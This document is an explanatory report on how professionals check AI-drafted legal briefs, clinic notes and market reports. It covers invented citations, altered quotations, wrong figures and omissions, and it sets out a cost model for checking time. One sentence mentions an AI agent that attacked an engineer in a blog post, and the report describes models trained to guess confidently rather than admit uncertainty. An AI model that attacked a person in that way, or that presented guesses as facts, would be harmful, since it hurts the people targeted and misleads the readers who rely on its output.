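# Human Checks on AI Drafts in Professional Work: Where They Go and Who Owns Them

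## How AI drafts change the work of checking

Checking an AI draft means comparing what the model wrote with the document that shows whether it is right. Lawyers, doctors, analysts, journalists and researchers now often start from AI drafts when they write court briefs, clinic notes or client reports. Some drafts contain wrong figures, altered quotations or citations to works that do not exist, and some leave out facts the reader needs. Anyone who uses these drafts has to decide which parts a person must check, when and how thoroughly to check them, and who is responsible for the result.

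A *defect* is an error or omission for which the person who commissioned the work would send the draft back. The *source of record* is the original document used to decide whether an item is right, such as the judgment, the accounts, the recording, or the patient's chart. Strictly, a *check* is one comparison of one item with its source of record, so a page with nine figures takes nine checks. An *escaped defect* is one that remains when the work goes out or someone acts on it.

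Well-staffed organizations also miss errors. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's best-known law firms, apologized to a federal judge in 2026 for a filing with fabricated case citations, according to the American Enterprise Institute commentary *A Ceaseless Struggle*. A KPMG publication about AI had the same problem, as Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*. The New York Times corrected an article that had presented an AI-generated summary of Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a remark he had made; the software developer Willison (2026) reprinted the correction on his weblog.

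### Why a wrong figure reads as smoothly as a right one

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text. It writes by repeatedly adding a word or part of a word that is likely to come next, given the request and the text so far. It can do this without consulting a source document. Many current products run a search first and give the model the results along with the request. This helps, but the model still writes its sentences the same way.

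*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods in a model's output, by separating facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, from facts that don't, such as a stranger's birthday. Models rarely misspell. But when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The paper derives a minimum error rate for facts without a pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The analysis also applies to models that search.

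A model nearly always gets the format of a citation right, because the arrangement of names, title, volume, page and year recurs throughout its training text. It is more likely to mismatch the names and the title, since the training text may have recorded that pairing only once. Figures carry a similar risk, because "grew by 6.3 percent in 2024" is good English whatever the true number. In human writing, a vague or clumsy sentence often shows where the writer was unsure. A model's draft seldom has such signs, because its fluency comes from common language patterns and doesn't depend on the facts being right.

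Later training has tended to preserve models' guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that sometimes answers "I don't know". People who rate answers during training also often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Requests for sources, which nearly always come with professional documents, can trigger invented citations. In the audit of ten commercial models in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), none of the 3,030 answers to prompts without such a request contained a formal citation, so every invented citation followed a request to cite.

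The newest models are much better, but their drafts are not necessarily ready to send. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the unevenness of Anthropic's latest model is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". However, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. The remaining errors can be harder to spot than an invented court case. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, in briefs that looked like ordinary legal writing and cited real cases.

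### What the older checks took for granted

Checking is much older than AI. In a law office, the cite-check often falls to a junior lawyer or a paralegal, who opens each case cited in a brief and confirms that the quotation is there word for word and that the case supports the sentence that cites it. *Beyond the Mirage*, from the New York State Bar Association, describes attorneys' duty to validate every fact and cite before filing as old-fashioned. A magazine fact-checker receives the writer's notes, recordings and phone numbers along with the article and checks each statement. In accounting, a large payment or a set of accounts often needs a second signature from someone who did not prepare it and can ask to see the invoices or working papers.

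These routines share the assumption, which rarely needed stating, that whoever wrote a sentence had opened its source. A lawyer who cited a case had read it, or at least a summary of it, and a reporter who quoted the mayor had heard the mayor say it. Writers still misread sources, swapped digits, and remembered quotations as better than they were. The second person was there to catch those slips, and could also ask the writer where something came from and expect a useful answer.

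A checker who doubts a sentence in an AI draft may have nobody to ask about it. The person who prompted the model may never have seen the works the draft cites, and the model can produce its answer in the same way it produced the doubtful sentence. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), recorded in Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, two New York lawyers cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court challenged them, they filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

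When AI writes the draft, the check is often the first time anyone looks at the source, rather than the second. A cite-checker who samples one citation in five is relying on somebody having opened the other four, which may not be true of an AI draft. For the same reason, lawyers have begun to interpret each other's mistakes differently. In *Bryan Garner on Words*, a column on legal language, Garner writes that a bad citation suggested carelessness a decade ago, but today it suggests that the lawyer may have relied on a machine's output without exercising independent judgment.

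Tools that search before they write reduce the problem of hallucination but do not eliminate it. They retrieve pages, but a reader can't tell from the draft alone whether a sentence matches the page it cites. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in such tools for legal research. Those tools are now old, and the current rate is presumably lower, though not necessarily zero.

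### How many cases courts have noticed

Charlotin's database is the usual measure of how much invented material gets through. It lists decisions from dozens of countries in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material made up by generative AI, plus some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90 percent from that year. The database had 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave the figure as 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

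This count covers only what courts noticed and wrote about. It omits fake citations that neither the judge nor the other side looked up, and everything in contracts, letters and consultants' reports that never came before a court. The UNC Law Library post says of the cases it discusses that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught". The count also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI over the same months. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

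The trend is less clear than the total. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, cited the database and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The quarterly figures that Robert reports have fallen since, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435, then 376, and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but some of the fall may be due to delay. The four figures add up to 1,390. Adding the late December total of 712 gives 2,102, about 230 short of the November total. The most likely explanation is that many decisions reach Charlotin long after the court issues them, in which case the figures for the latest quarters will keep rising.

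Most of these cases do not involve professionals. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, by Hicks's account, and most of the others involve people who represent themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the British barrister Lee (2026), lists 64 of its 100 entries under self-represented parties and 18 under lawyers. It includes suspected and disputed incidents, and Lee warns that the shares do not establish who errs more often. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn reviewed 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90 percent of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. That share does not establish that small firms err more often either, because they dominate the American profession.

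Measuring an error rate requires someone to check the work item by item. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts and looked up more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, invented 6.57 percent of the citations in its raw drafts.

The best evidence on finished work comes from science. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to real titles. Some references failed to match even before ChatGPT, for reasons such as odd formatting, so the researchers used that earlier failure rate as a baseline and treated only the excess as invented. In a sample of published journal articles, the excess had reached 0.27 percent of references by August 2025. Across four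 large collections, the researchers estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025, spread thinly among real ones in many papers.

### What "a human reviewed it" can mean

In an invented example, a consulting firm owes a client a 12-page report on a market the client may enter. A model drafts the report with 40 figures, 25 citations and 8 quotations, a total of 73 items that each have a source of record. The analyst who wrote the request receives the draft, an editor works on it next, and a partner signs the report and sends it. Each transfer of the draft from one to the next is a *handoff*.

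If the model invented citations as often as GPT-5.1 did in the legal test, the 25 citations would include one or two fakes on average. If it invented 1 percent of citations, and the errors were independent, more than one in five such reports would still contain at least one fake.

When somebody tells a client that a human has reviewed a report, they may mean only that an editor read it for sense. An editor can do that for 12 pages in about an hour, and will find a paragraph that contradicts an earlier one or a chart without units. But the editor will miss a market size of 4.2 billion dollars where the source has 2.4 billion, because the sentence still makes sense with the wrong number.

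Checking items against sources is slower and duller. The analyst opens the statistical office's table, finds the row, compares the number, and goes on to the next of the 73 items. The analyst also has to check that each source supports the claim. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes real cases cited for points they do not support. Such citations pass a database search and may pass a quick skim. Even a faultless check of all 73 items will miss omissions, such as a competitor the draft never mentions, because there is no line to compare.

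Somebody also has to judge whether the evidence supports the advice to enter the market, even if every item is right. Hicks names no tool for the legal version of this task, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case. The Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation's *The Verification Shift* (2026), an opinion piece without data, goes further, arguing that any verifier must understand the work well enough to challenge it. That seems right for judging an argument, but patience probably matters more than seniority when comparing a number with a table.

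*Sign-off* is the act by which the partner takes responsibility for the finished report. Pfefferkorn sets a strict standard for lawyers, who must be able to stand behind every word of every brief filed over their signature. But signing does not itself involve comparing the document with anything.

Scientific publishing gives some idea of how much these meanings can differ. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 preprints (papers posted before peer review) with unmatched references through to their journal versions, and estimate that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained after editors and peer reviewers had handled the papers. Reviewers mostly judge the argument, and few would say they had promised to open every reference.

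The market report can fail in the same way even when three conscientious people work on it. The editor assumes that the analyst opened the sources, because analysts always did when they wrote the reports themselves. The analyst assumes that the editor will check the facts. The partner sees two names on the cover sheet and signs. The firm lacks a *verification step*, a point in the work where specified checks must be finished before the draft moves on. Each check also needs an *owner*, a named person who does it or makes sure it is done, answers for the result, and can stop the report from going out.

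## What has to be checked: facts, figures, quotations, citations and omissions

Checking starts with a list, because it is hard to tell from a page of prose how many checks it needs. The analyst goes through the draft sentence by sentence and marks every number, date, name, quotation and citation, plus any other statement that a document could prove wrong. Each item gets a row with its place in the draft, its source of record and the result of the check.

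Suppose the invented market report contains this sentence: Company A, the market leader, raised its sales by 6.3 percent to 300 million dollars in 2025, "our strongest year yet", according to its chief executive. That sentence needs five rows, one each for the company's rank, the growth rate, the sales figure, the wording of the quotation and the identity of the speaker. A citation after it would add a sixth.

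Some rows will have no source of record. The analyst then has to find one or cut the claim, since asking the model again only produces more text to check. Judgments such as "the market is attractive" don't get their own row, because no single document can confirm them.

The analyst also needs a written rule for what counts as a defect, because the rule can change the count. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which turn a consultation into a draft of the doctor's note. The scribes wrote 565 notes on the same 142 consultations, none of which involved a real patient. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of models then discarded any that it could defensibly explain away. At least one error remained in 31.3 percent of the notes. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician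 upheld 12 of 12. The scribes had no patient records to consult, and the share falls to 24.8 percent if the count excludes the invented identities and dates that a record might have prevented.

The researchers then had one of the panel's models apply a looser standard to a fifth of the notes, keeping any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes counted as having an error rose from 27.8 percent to 96.5 percent. Fox and colleagues treat neither figure as the true rate, but if a defect is anything the person who commissioned the work would send back, the looser standard is closer to that definition. The two clinicians also reviewed 13 errors that the panel had rated important but discarded, and they judged all 13 genuine.

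### Citations

A citation can fail because the work doesn't exist, because the details given belong to a different work, or because the work doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Each of these needs a separate check.

Charlotin sorts the defects in his database of court decisions into similar categories, mainly these: *fabricated* material, *false quotes* and *misrepresented* sources, which are real but do not support the point they are cited for. In a copy of the database from April 2026, 43 of the 50 latest decisions involved something fabricated, 21 a misrepresentation and 15 a false quotation, with many decisions in more than one category. A search for the case name would have caught most of the fabrications. But 29 of the 50 decisions involved at least one false quotation or misrepresentation, which such a search cannot catch. The real proportion may be higher, since an invented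 case is probably the easiest of these defects for a court to notice.

To check that a work exists, the checker opens the copy published by the court, journal or other organization. A search result is weaker evidence. One of the eight researchers interviewed for *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues, 2025) pastes titles from ChatGPT into Google Scholar. This is a sensible first step, but Google Scholar also lists some works found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper can have an entry there.

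Even a specialist database can briefly include an invented case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge attached one of the invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his decision as a warning. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both initially included the invented opinion's full text, then removed it within days. A hurried checker could also mistake a real 2008 case, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, for the invented one.

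The second check compares the citation's names, title, court or journal, year, volume and page with the work's first page. A fake citation often pairs an invented case name with the volume and page number of a real case. The link then works, so a checker who only clicks it will pass the citation. Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one at the same reference.

For the third check, the checker finds the relevant passage, reads the text around it and compares it with the sentence in the draft. A sentence in a judgment may be the losing side's argument, which the court summarized before rejecting it. A paper may mention a result only to dispute it, or may report an effect in one country that the draft extends to all countries. The checker can't detect these errors from the title, and often can't from the abstract.

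The citation also has to be beside the right sentence in the current version of the draft. The researchers who spoke to Nogueira and colleagues found that AI rewriting often moved citations to unrelated passages and subtly changed what sentences meant. A citation that supported its sentence may no longer do so after the model has shortened the paragraph.

According to UNC Law Library, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules in late May 2026 to require verification that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This wording plainly covers the first two checks, but whether it covers the third depends on how a court reads "accurately".

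In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware case, a lawyer skipped the third check even after a warning, according to the judge's order of 1 July (Will, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief on 22 January in a dispute over the payment of legal fees. Five days later, the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the lawyer acknowledged that he had used generative AI to revise the text, and he filed a corrected brief. In it, he kept the false statements of law but removed their quotation marks. A day after that, he wrote to the court that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

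Will gives the example of *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real 2002 decision. The corrected brief still cited it for the idea that fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for others, almost always have a financial stake aligned with the entity they serve. That idea does not appear in the decision, which concerns the use of a company's money for someone's personal benefit.

In the database's terms, the lawyer had turned false quotations into misrepresentations, which are harder to find because checking a paraphrase means reading the judgment rather than searching it for a quoted sentence. Will ordered the lawyer to explain whether he had personally reviewed the opinions when he made the correction. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that a junior attorney and a paralegal had done the original citation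 check. The lawyer later accepted full responsibility, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

*Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes another case with the same complaint. The plaintiff filed several correction notices, but the defendant still asked for sanctions, partly on the ground that the plaintiff had not corrected all the errors. When one item fails a check, it is safer to reopen every source in that part of the draft, because the model may have produced the other items the same way.

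### Quotations

The source of record for a quotation is the recording, published text or letter in which the words first appeared. A summary or a news story that repeats the words is not enough. The checker searches the original for five or six distinctive words, then compares the whole quotation word by word, including any "not" and any words cut from the middle. If the search finds nothing, a line break or a bad scan may be the cause, so the checker tries a shorter phrase and then reads the passage.

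The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) checked a motion that attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*. *Deutsch* is a real case, but it dealt with a request for an arrest warrant and doesn't contain the sentence. The judge searched other cases, in Delaware and elsewhere, and couldn't find it. The sentence reads like something a judge would write, so a reader who knows the subject might well accept it.

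Altered quotations can also get into text that a person wrote. On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer an AI agent had attacked in a blog post. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article attributed to him, and the site retracted it. In *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Harrison Dupré reports that Benj Edwards, one of the article's two writers, said he was working with a fever and had tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract verbatim passages from the source material. Edwards said that when the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with "a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words rather than his actual words".

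According to Techdirt, the tool had failed because Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs. A model that cannot open a page can still write plausible text for it. Shambaugh described the error more harshly than Edwards did, writing that the quotations "never existed". Whether the model paraphrased or invented them, a search of the blog post for the quoted words would have found no match. The article had two bylines, and Edwards said that his colleague had no part in the error.

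In a larger case in March, the Dutch newspaper NRC alleged that Peter Vandermeersch, a senior journalist at the publisher Mediahuis, had put dozens of false quotations into 15 of 53 articles, according to *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026). The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI* reports that Vandermeersch said he had relied on AI summaries, "trusting they were accurate". Even an accurate summary is a poor source of quotations, because it is meant to replace the original wording. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), one of the people he misquoted describes learning of it from a Dutch freelancer, who had read one of the articles, suspected AI and got in touch.

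Once the words match, the checker confirms who said them and what they were about. Transcripts sometimes attribute one speaker's answer to another. A chief executive who says "this is a disaster" may be describing a competitor's product, or repeating a critic's line before rejecting it. Reading the question and the surrounding sentences usually makes this clear. If the draft translates a quotation, somebody who reads the original language has to check it against the original wording.

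### Figures

For a company's sales, the source of record is the published accounts or the filing with the regulator. For a population or a price index, it is the statistical office's table. The checker finds the right row and column and reads the heading, unit and any footnote before comparing the digits.

This order matters because many wrong figures do appear in the source, but for a different period, unit or company. A company's third-quarter report often prints results for three months and for nine months side by side. If Company A had sales of $75 million in the quarter and $225 million in the year to date, a draft might give its quarterly sales as $225 million. A checker who searches the report for "225" will find it and pass a figure that is three times too high. The same thing can happen when a draft takes a figure from last year's column or reads a table in thousands as millions.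 When a model has searched several documents, it may also give a parent company's sales as a subsidiary's, or mix up two competitors.

In the audit by Fox and colleagues, a scribe made this kind of error with a dose. The clinician told the patient to take up to two 500-milligram tablets of paracetamol four times a day. The note had "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the maximum dose the clinician gave. Both numbers in the note are in the recording, and the missing "two" is easy to overlook.

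A response rate in an AI draft can match the source table exactly and still mislead if the draft gives the wrong week or the wrong definition of a response. AMWA Northern California's *The Verification Bottleneck*, a report on a talk to medical writers, recommends separate checklists for AI drafts of regulatory documents because the typical errors differ. Its examples include misread source data and wrong definitions of end points, the outcomes a clinical trial is designed to measure.

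Swapping two neighboring digits changes a number by a multiple of nine; 42 and 24, for example, differ by 18. When a column misses its printed total by a multiple of nine, the checker can look for a swap, as bookkeepers have long done. This doesn't help with a lone figure, which the checker has to compare with its source digit by digit.

The analyst has to recalculate any figure that the draft derives from others and check that the denominator is the right one. Company A's 300 million dollars in sales is 12.5 percent of a 2.4 billion dollar market. If the draft instead divides by the 1 billion dollars that customers spend online, it gets 30 percent. The division is correct, but the denominator is wrong unless the sentence is about the online market and Company A made all its sales there.

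Growth rates go wrong in much the same way. A market that goes from 2.0 to 2.4 billion dollars has grown by 20 percent, but dividing the increase by the later figure gives 16.7. If the growth took three years, the annual rate is about 6.3 percent because growth compounds, but dividing 20 by three gives 6.7. All of these numbers look plausible. An analyst can catch the errors quickly by redoing the calculation in a spreadsheet, provided that the inputs come from the source of record and not from the draft.

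### Other facts

The remaining facts are names, dates, places, job titles and statements about what happened or how things stand. The source of record depends on the fact. It is a company register for who the directors are, a court docket for a case's filing date, and a patient's chart or a recording for what a doctor prescribed.

Wrong names can look ordinary. In the scribe audit, a patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an allergy tablet. When one patient's name was inaudible, the note called the patient Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy. A doctor might notice that last error right away, but the first two fit easily into a list of medicines.

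AI scribes also recorded things as done that had not been done. They recorded a heart test as performed that day when the clinic still had to arrange it, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. The checker therefore has to confirm both that the source mentions an event and that the event took place.

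Fox and colleagues describe an error that even a more careful comparison can miss. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately changed to a wrist brace, but one scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied. A checker who searches the transcript for the splint will find it and may stop there. The same can happen with a contract term that a later amendment replaced, or a forecast that a company withdrew a month later, so the checker has to read past the first match.

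Claims that used to be true are even harder to catch, because a real source supports them. In June 2026, for example, UNC Law Library still used the present tense for the range of 17 to 33 percent that a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues gave for legal research tools.

Newer evidence does not replace that range. Princeton CITP's figure for GPT-5.1 counts only invented citations from a general chatbot. In *United States v. Farris*, an appeal decided in April 2026, the tool was Westlaw CoCounsel, from one of the main legal publishers. Charlotin lists two false quotations and one invented work of legal commentary in that case. It shows that specialist tools can still produce such errors, but one case cannot establish how often they do. A careful draft would give the old range with its year.

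For any claim in the present tense, the checker needs to find the date of the source and look for anything more recent. Chief executives leave, courts overturn judgments, and statistical offices revise their figures. For a report about a moving market, the row should also show the date of the check.

### Omissions

Checking each line of a draft won't reveal what the draft omits, so the reviewer has to list what should be there from the source. In one of the audited consultations, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy information.

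A checker looking for omissions lists what the reader will need from the recording, the contract or the research file, ideally before reading the draft. Each entry becomes a question with a definite answer, such as whether the note gives the patient's allergy status. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that this method helped AI reviewers, which did little better than chance when asked in general whether anything was missing. People may need the method less, since the paper cites an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. But those physicians knew what a note should contain, and a junior analyst working on an unfamiliar market may not have the equivalent knowledge.

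An older document written by a person is a poor substitute for the source. Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in one collection more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. A checker who took the list from such a note would have carried over its gaps.

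A list of everything in an hour's recording would be far too long, so the checker has to decide what matters. Opinions on that vary a good deal. When two AI models graded the importance of the same details, they agreed barely more than they would have by chance. Agreement was much better with a written rule, although that test also used a different pair of models and a different set of details. The rule gave a fact the top grade if losing it would plausibly change treatment or safety. For the market report, the top grade would go to any fact that could change whether the client enters the market.

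Missing facts are harder to notice when a note repeats information. In the corrected notes that Fox and colleagues used for their tests, about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. If a finding is missing from the examination section but still mentioned in the conclusion, the note will read normally and a word search will find it, but the next doctor who looks for it in the examination section won't. The list should therefore record where the reader needs each fact.

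Some omissions recur often enough to be kept permanently on the checklist. One of the three scribes left out the diagnosis that the clinician had stated to the patient. It did this in 22 consultations and in both of its note formats. A clinic that has seen a product do this a few times can add "stated diagnosis" to the checklist for every note.

It is uncertain what share of errors are omissions. Fox and colleagues collect earlier audits in which omissions made up 54 percent of one scribe's errors, 83 percent of another's, 76 percent across five scribes and 86 percent for ChatGPT-4 working from transcripts. In their own audit, the share was 23 percent. The audits differed in both the products they tested and the standards they applied. Fox and colleagues' panel rejected suspected omissions that it considered immaterial, and sometimes those where the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The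 results are closer when notes are counted instead of errors. Omissions affected 15.4 percent of the notes in their audit, and in an earlier pilot doctors reported them in 18 percent of their own AI-drafted notes. At either rate, a clinic that doesn't check for omissions will miss many of them.

To check the market report for omissions, the analyst needs at least one source from outside the draft's own, such as the regulator's register of licensed firms, because the model may have chosen the draft's sources. If none of the 25 cited works mentions a competitor, a list made from those works won't either. The analyst should also check the draft against the client's original questions.

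### The list for the market report

The earlier count of 73 items covered only figures, citations and quotations. Marking up the text adds, say, 20 other facts, and the list of things the report must contain adds 15 entries. The minutes below are untimed assumptions for an analyst who already has access to the sources. They total 580 minutes, or nearly ten hours, compared with about an hour for the editor to read the report for sense. The real total could be lower, because the analyst may be able to check several rows against one open document. Checking that the cited works support the report's claims takes more than a third of the time, and the Delaware lawyer left out this check.

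| Item | Source of record | Check | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copied figures | Company accounts, statistical tables | Compare company, period, unit and definition, then the digits | 30 × 3 = 90 |
| 10 calculated figures | The same, for each input | Confirm the inputs and the denominator, then recalculate | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| 25 citations: existence | The work itself, from its publisher | Open the work | 25 × 1 = 25 |
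| 25 citations: identification | The work's first page | Compare names, title, date and page | 25 × 1 = 25 |
| 25 citations: support | The relevant passage and the text around it | Compare the passage with the sentence in the draft | 25 × 8 = 200 |
| 8 quotations | Recording, transcript or published original | Compare word for word, then confirm speaker and context | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| 20 other facts | Company registers, official notices, contracts | Compare names, dates and status, then look for later changes | 20 × 3 = 60 |
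| 15 required points | Client's questions, regulator's register, research file | Write the list from the sources, then look for each point in the draft | 60 + 15 × 2 = 90 |
| **Total** | | | **580** |

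## Deciding what to delegate once checking is counted

The 580 minutes of checking also affect whether to ask a model for the draft at all. Suppose the analyst could research and write the market report without AI in 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. With a model, the analyst spends 60 minutes writing instructions and collecting files, 20 minutes waiting and 580 minutes checking. That totals 660 minutes, so the job goes at most 3.6 times as fast, even with a perfect draft. An analyst who already knew the market and could write the report in 16 hours would finish at most 1.5 times as fast with the model, and five hours of repairs would cancel the gain.

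In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Lijo (2026) writes this limit on the speedup as H/(P + L + V), where H is the time the task takes unaided, P is the time to specify it for the model, L is the time spent waiting for the output, and V is the time spent checking it. A faster model shortens only L, which is often small already. A more accurate model reduces repairs, but it raises the limit only if the person can also spend less time checking.

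### How long to check

Lijo treats checking as a search for a single defect. If a draft contains a defect that takes κ (kappa) minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes, called the *catch rate*, is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where e is about 2.718. If κ is 5 minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63 percent of defects, ten minutes finds 86 percent and fifteen minutes finds 95 percent. The gains shrink because each further five minutes finds 63 percent of the defects that remain.

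Suppose a defect takes 10 minutes to repair if checking finds it (R), but 600 minutes of somebody's time later if it escapes (c). Finding it saves c − R, or 590 minutes. If q is the share of drafts with a defect, the first minute of checking has a chance of about q/5 of finding one, so it saves an average of about q × 590/5 minutes. That exceeds the minute spent only if q is above 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. This threshold is the *break-even error rate*, and its general formula is κ/(c − R), where κ is 5 minutes in this example. Below it, checking takes more time than it saves.

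Above the break-even rate, the worker should continue until another minute of checking saves only a minute. That point comes after κ ln(q/b) minutes, where b is the break-even error rate and ln is the natural logarithm. If 10 percent of drafts have a defect, the best checking time is 5 × ln(10/0.85), or about 12 minutes. The same calculation gives these results for other error rates:

| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time (minutes) | Catch rate | Drafts that go out with a defect |
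|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column shows that the same share of defective work goes out whether the model errs in 20 percent of drafts or in 1 percent. With the better model, the worker sooner reaches the point where another minute of checking isn't worth spending, and stops there. A better model therefore saves time but doesn't reduce the share of defective work until its error rate falls below break-even, where checking is no longer worth the time. This result depends on the worker cutting the checking time as the model improves. Someone who kept checking for 12 minutes regardless would let fewer defects through.

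As long as checking is still worthwhile, each tenfold drop in the error rate shortens it by about 2.3κ, or 11.5 minutes here. If the stakes are high enough, going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy therefore saves as much checking time as going from 90 to 99.

Making a draft easier to check can improve both speed and quality. Suppose the model gives a page number for every claim, and this halves κ to 2.5 minutes. The break-even rate falls to 0.42 percent. For drafts with a 10 percent error rate, the best checking time drops from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes, and half as many defects escape. When the error rate is closer to break-even, the worker should check more because checking is easier, so the job may take slightly longer.

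The same figures can help a worker decide whether to delegate a small task. At a 10 percent error rate, the worker spends an average of 12.3 minutes per draft on checking and about 1 minute on repairs. Defects that the check misses add about 5 minutes per draft. With another 10 minutes to specify the task and wait, the total is about 28 minutes. A person who can do the task correctly in 20 minutes should keep it. But if 2 percent of that person's own work went out with a defect, this would add an average of 12 minutes, for a total of 32, and delegating would take slightly less time.

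### The cost of trusting a model too much

A worker needs the error rate to choose how long to check a draft, and most people have to guess it. By Lijo's formula, a worker who underestimates the rate by a factor of m loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, including time later lost to defects the check missed. The formula applies as long as the worker still checks something.

For example, a worker who believes that 1 percent of drafts have a defect, when the true figure is 10 percent, checks for less than a minute instead of 12. The timesheet shows a saving of about 12 minutes, but 8.5 percent of drafts go out with a defect instead of 0.85 percent, and the average net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. The opposite mistake, overestimating the error rate tenfold, loses only 7 minutes. A firm that has not measured the model's error rate should therefore guess high. In Lijo's experiment with an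 AI reviewer, an understated error rate likewise led to less checking and more missed defects.

An analyst under deadline can save the 12 minutes by skipping a check, and months later the client may spend the 600 minutes working out why two numbers disagree. The partner answers to the client, so the partner should set c. The value should also vary by item, because a wrong market size could change the client's decision and a wrong page number probably won't.

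### What the formulas assume

Lijo assumes that each draft has at most one defect that matters, that repairs introduce no new defects, and that checks raise no *false alarms* (correct items marked as wrong). Lijo also assumes that the worker chooses the checking time in advance and takes full account of later costs. The market report breaks the first assumption because several of its 73 figures, citations and quotations could be wrong at once.

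The limit H/(P + L + V) holds without any of these assumptions. The direction of the over-trust result is also fairly robust. Underestimating the error rate never makes a worker check more or let fewer defects through, however long defects take to find. But the exact loss, the logarithmic formula for checking time, and the constant rate of escaped defects all depend on the detection formula. When Lijo tried two other detection curves, checking time no longer followed the logarithm and the escape rate was no longer constant.

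The escape rate also doesn't stay constant if the worker stops checking after finding one defect. Then 0.60 percent of drafts go out with a defect when the model errs in 30 percent of them, and 0.84 percent when it errs in 2 percent, so slightly more defective drafts go out with the better model. Lijo has not tested any of these predictions on people.

The detection formula applies when someone searches a draft without knowing where the defect might be. An analyst with a list of items can instead compare each figure with the right row of the accounts, which takes three minutes per figure and normally settles whether it is right. A check that takes t minutes and reliably finds the error is worth doing when the item's error rate is above t/(c − R).

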